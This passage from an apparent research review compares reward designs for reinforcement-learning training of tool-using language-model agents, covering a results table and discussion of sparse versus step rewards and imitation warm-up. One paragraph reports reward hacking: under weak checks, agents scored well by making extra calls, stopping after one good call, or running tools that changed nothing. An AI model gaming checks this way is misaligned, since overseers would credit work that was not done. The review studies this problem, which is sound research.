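| Jin and colleagues | 7B model, search questions | Retrieval reward added | Model, PPO, format reward | 43.4 → 41.9 | – |
| TIER, Kulkarni and colleagues | Qwen3-8B, DepthBench | Schema and execution rewards added | Starting model, tasks | 66.2 → 98.6 | – |
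| Dupty and colleagues | Qwen2.5-1.5B, new ALFWorld scenes | Duplicate-observation penalty added | Settings, seed, training steps | 34.4 → 52.3 | Repeated observations: 61.8% → 36.6% of steps |
| Modecrua and colleagues | Qwen3.5-4B, airline tasks | Sparse → calibrated | Learning rate, KL coefficient, steps | 64.6 → 62.0 | – |
| MT-GRPO, Wei and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B, two-turn trivia | One total → credit at each turn | Starting model, training steps | 33.5 → 50.1 | All calls ran in both |
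| *Lean4AgenticRL* | Qwen3.5-9B, software repair | Penalties added to stage rewards | Starting model, training steps | 49.4 → 56.0 | About 16% fewer |
| Dariani and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B, chemistry tools | Recall → recall and precision | Starting model, training steps | Rollouts without an answer: 97 → 0 | 18.3 → 3.1 |
| DeLoop study, Chen and colleagues | Qwen3-8B, CodeGym | No training → loop penalty | Starting model, test tasks | 25.1 → 24.7 | Steps: 15.0 → 6.4 |
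| Cheng and colleagues | Qwen3-8B, travel booking | Call score only → both scores | Model, questions | Turn accuracy: 32.2 → 52.1 | Call accuracy: 15.3% → 49.5% |
| *Screenshots or Tools?* | Computer-use agent | No training → tool bonus | Starting model | No gain | Tool adoption: 3% → 33% |

The changes in the first nine rows range from −2.6 to +32.4 points, so an average would mean little. Several of the largest gains come from experiments in which the agent learned almost nothing from the sparser reward. *StepTool*'s final-reward agent did no better than imitation, and the outcome-only agents in *Process vs. Outcome Reward* and *Coverage, Not Targeting* did worse than their untrained models. When the sparse reward worked well, as in travel planning, adding partial credit made little difference. The airline comparison doesn't fit this pattern, because its sparse reward barely helped and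 the calibrated reward did slightly worse.

When a sparse-reward baseline fails, the task may need denser rewards, or the researchers may just have chosen poor settings for the sparse run. Even the turn limit can affect the result. When Wang and Ammanabrolu raised it from 10 tool calls to 40 on software tasks and also allowed longer responses, the trained agent's success rate rose from 3% to 22%.

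A model's success rate before reinforcement learning is, by itself, a poor predictor of how much it will improve. In *WebAgent-R1*, a 3-billion-parameter model that started at 6.1% without imitation training got slightly worse under a binary reward. The smallest travel-planning model started at 6.9% after imitation training and reached 33.8%. The two models had different tasks and different basic skills. The web agent often left out required arguments, so it may have needed practice making valid calls more than a higher starting success rate.

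**Task length.** Both studies that reported single-search and multi-search questions separately found that step rewards helped more on the multi-search ones. TIER's advantage was also much larger on tasks with two or more calls. But longer tasks are usually harder, so the larger gains could come from difficulty rather than length. The travel-planning agents learned well from a sparse reward even though their example rollouts averaged nine calls. A better test would compare the benefit of step rewards on short and long tasks with the same starting success rate.

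Weak checks explain several of the worst results. They let agents score well by making extra calls, by making one good call and stopping, or by running a tool that changed nothing. The success of the three-level reward suggests that a check can be coarse, as long as higher scores reflect real progress.

Supervised imitation before reinforcement learning often helps, but not always. In *WebAgent-R1*, it raised the 3-billion-parameter model's score from 6.1% to 20.0%, and reinforcement learning with a binary reward then raised it to 33.9%. Imitation mattered less for the 32-billion-parameter model in *MUA-RL*, which improved from 23.5% to 41.0% on the airline tasks with reinforcement learning alone and reached 45.4% with both stages. For Cheng and colleagues' Qwen3 model, imitation before GRPO lowered the best score on new questions from 36.4% to 31.1%.

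*WebAgent-R1* and *MUA-RL* varied the warm-up but kept the reward binary, while Wu and colleagues varied the reward but gave every model the same kind of warm-up. These experiments therefore don't show whether step rewards can replace a warm-up. Training models with each type of reward, with and without an imitation warm-up, would show whether step rewards still help once a model can make valid calls.
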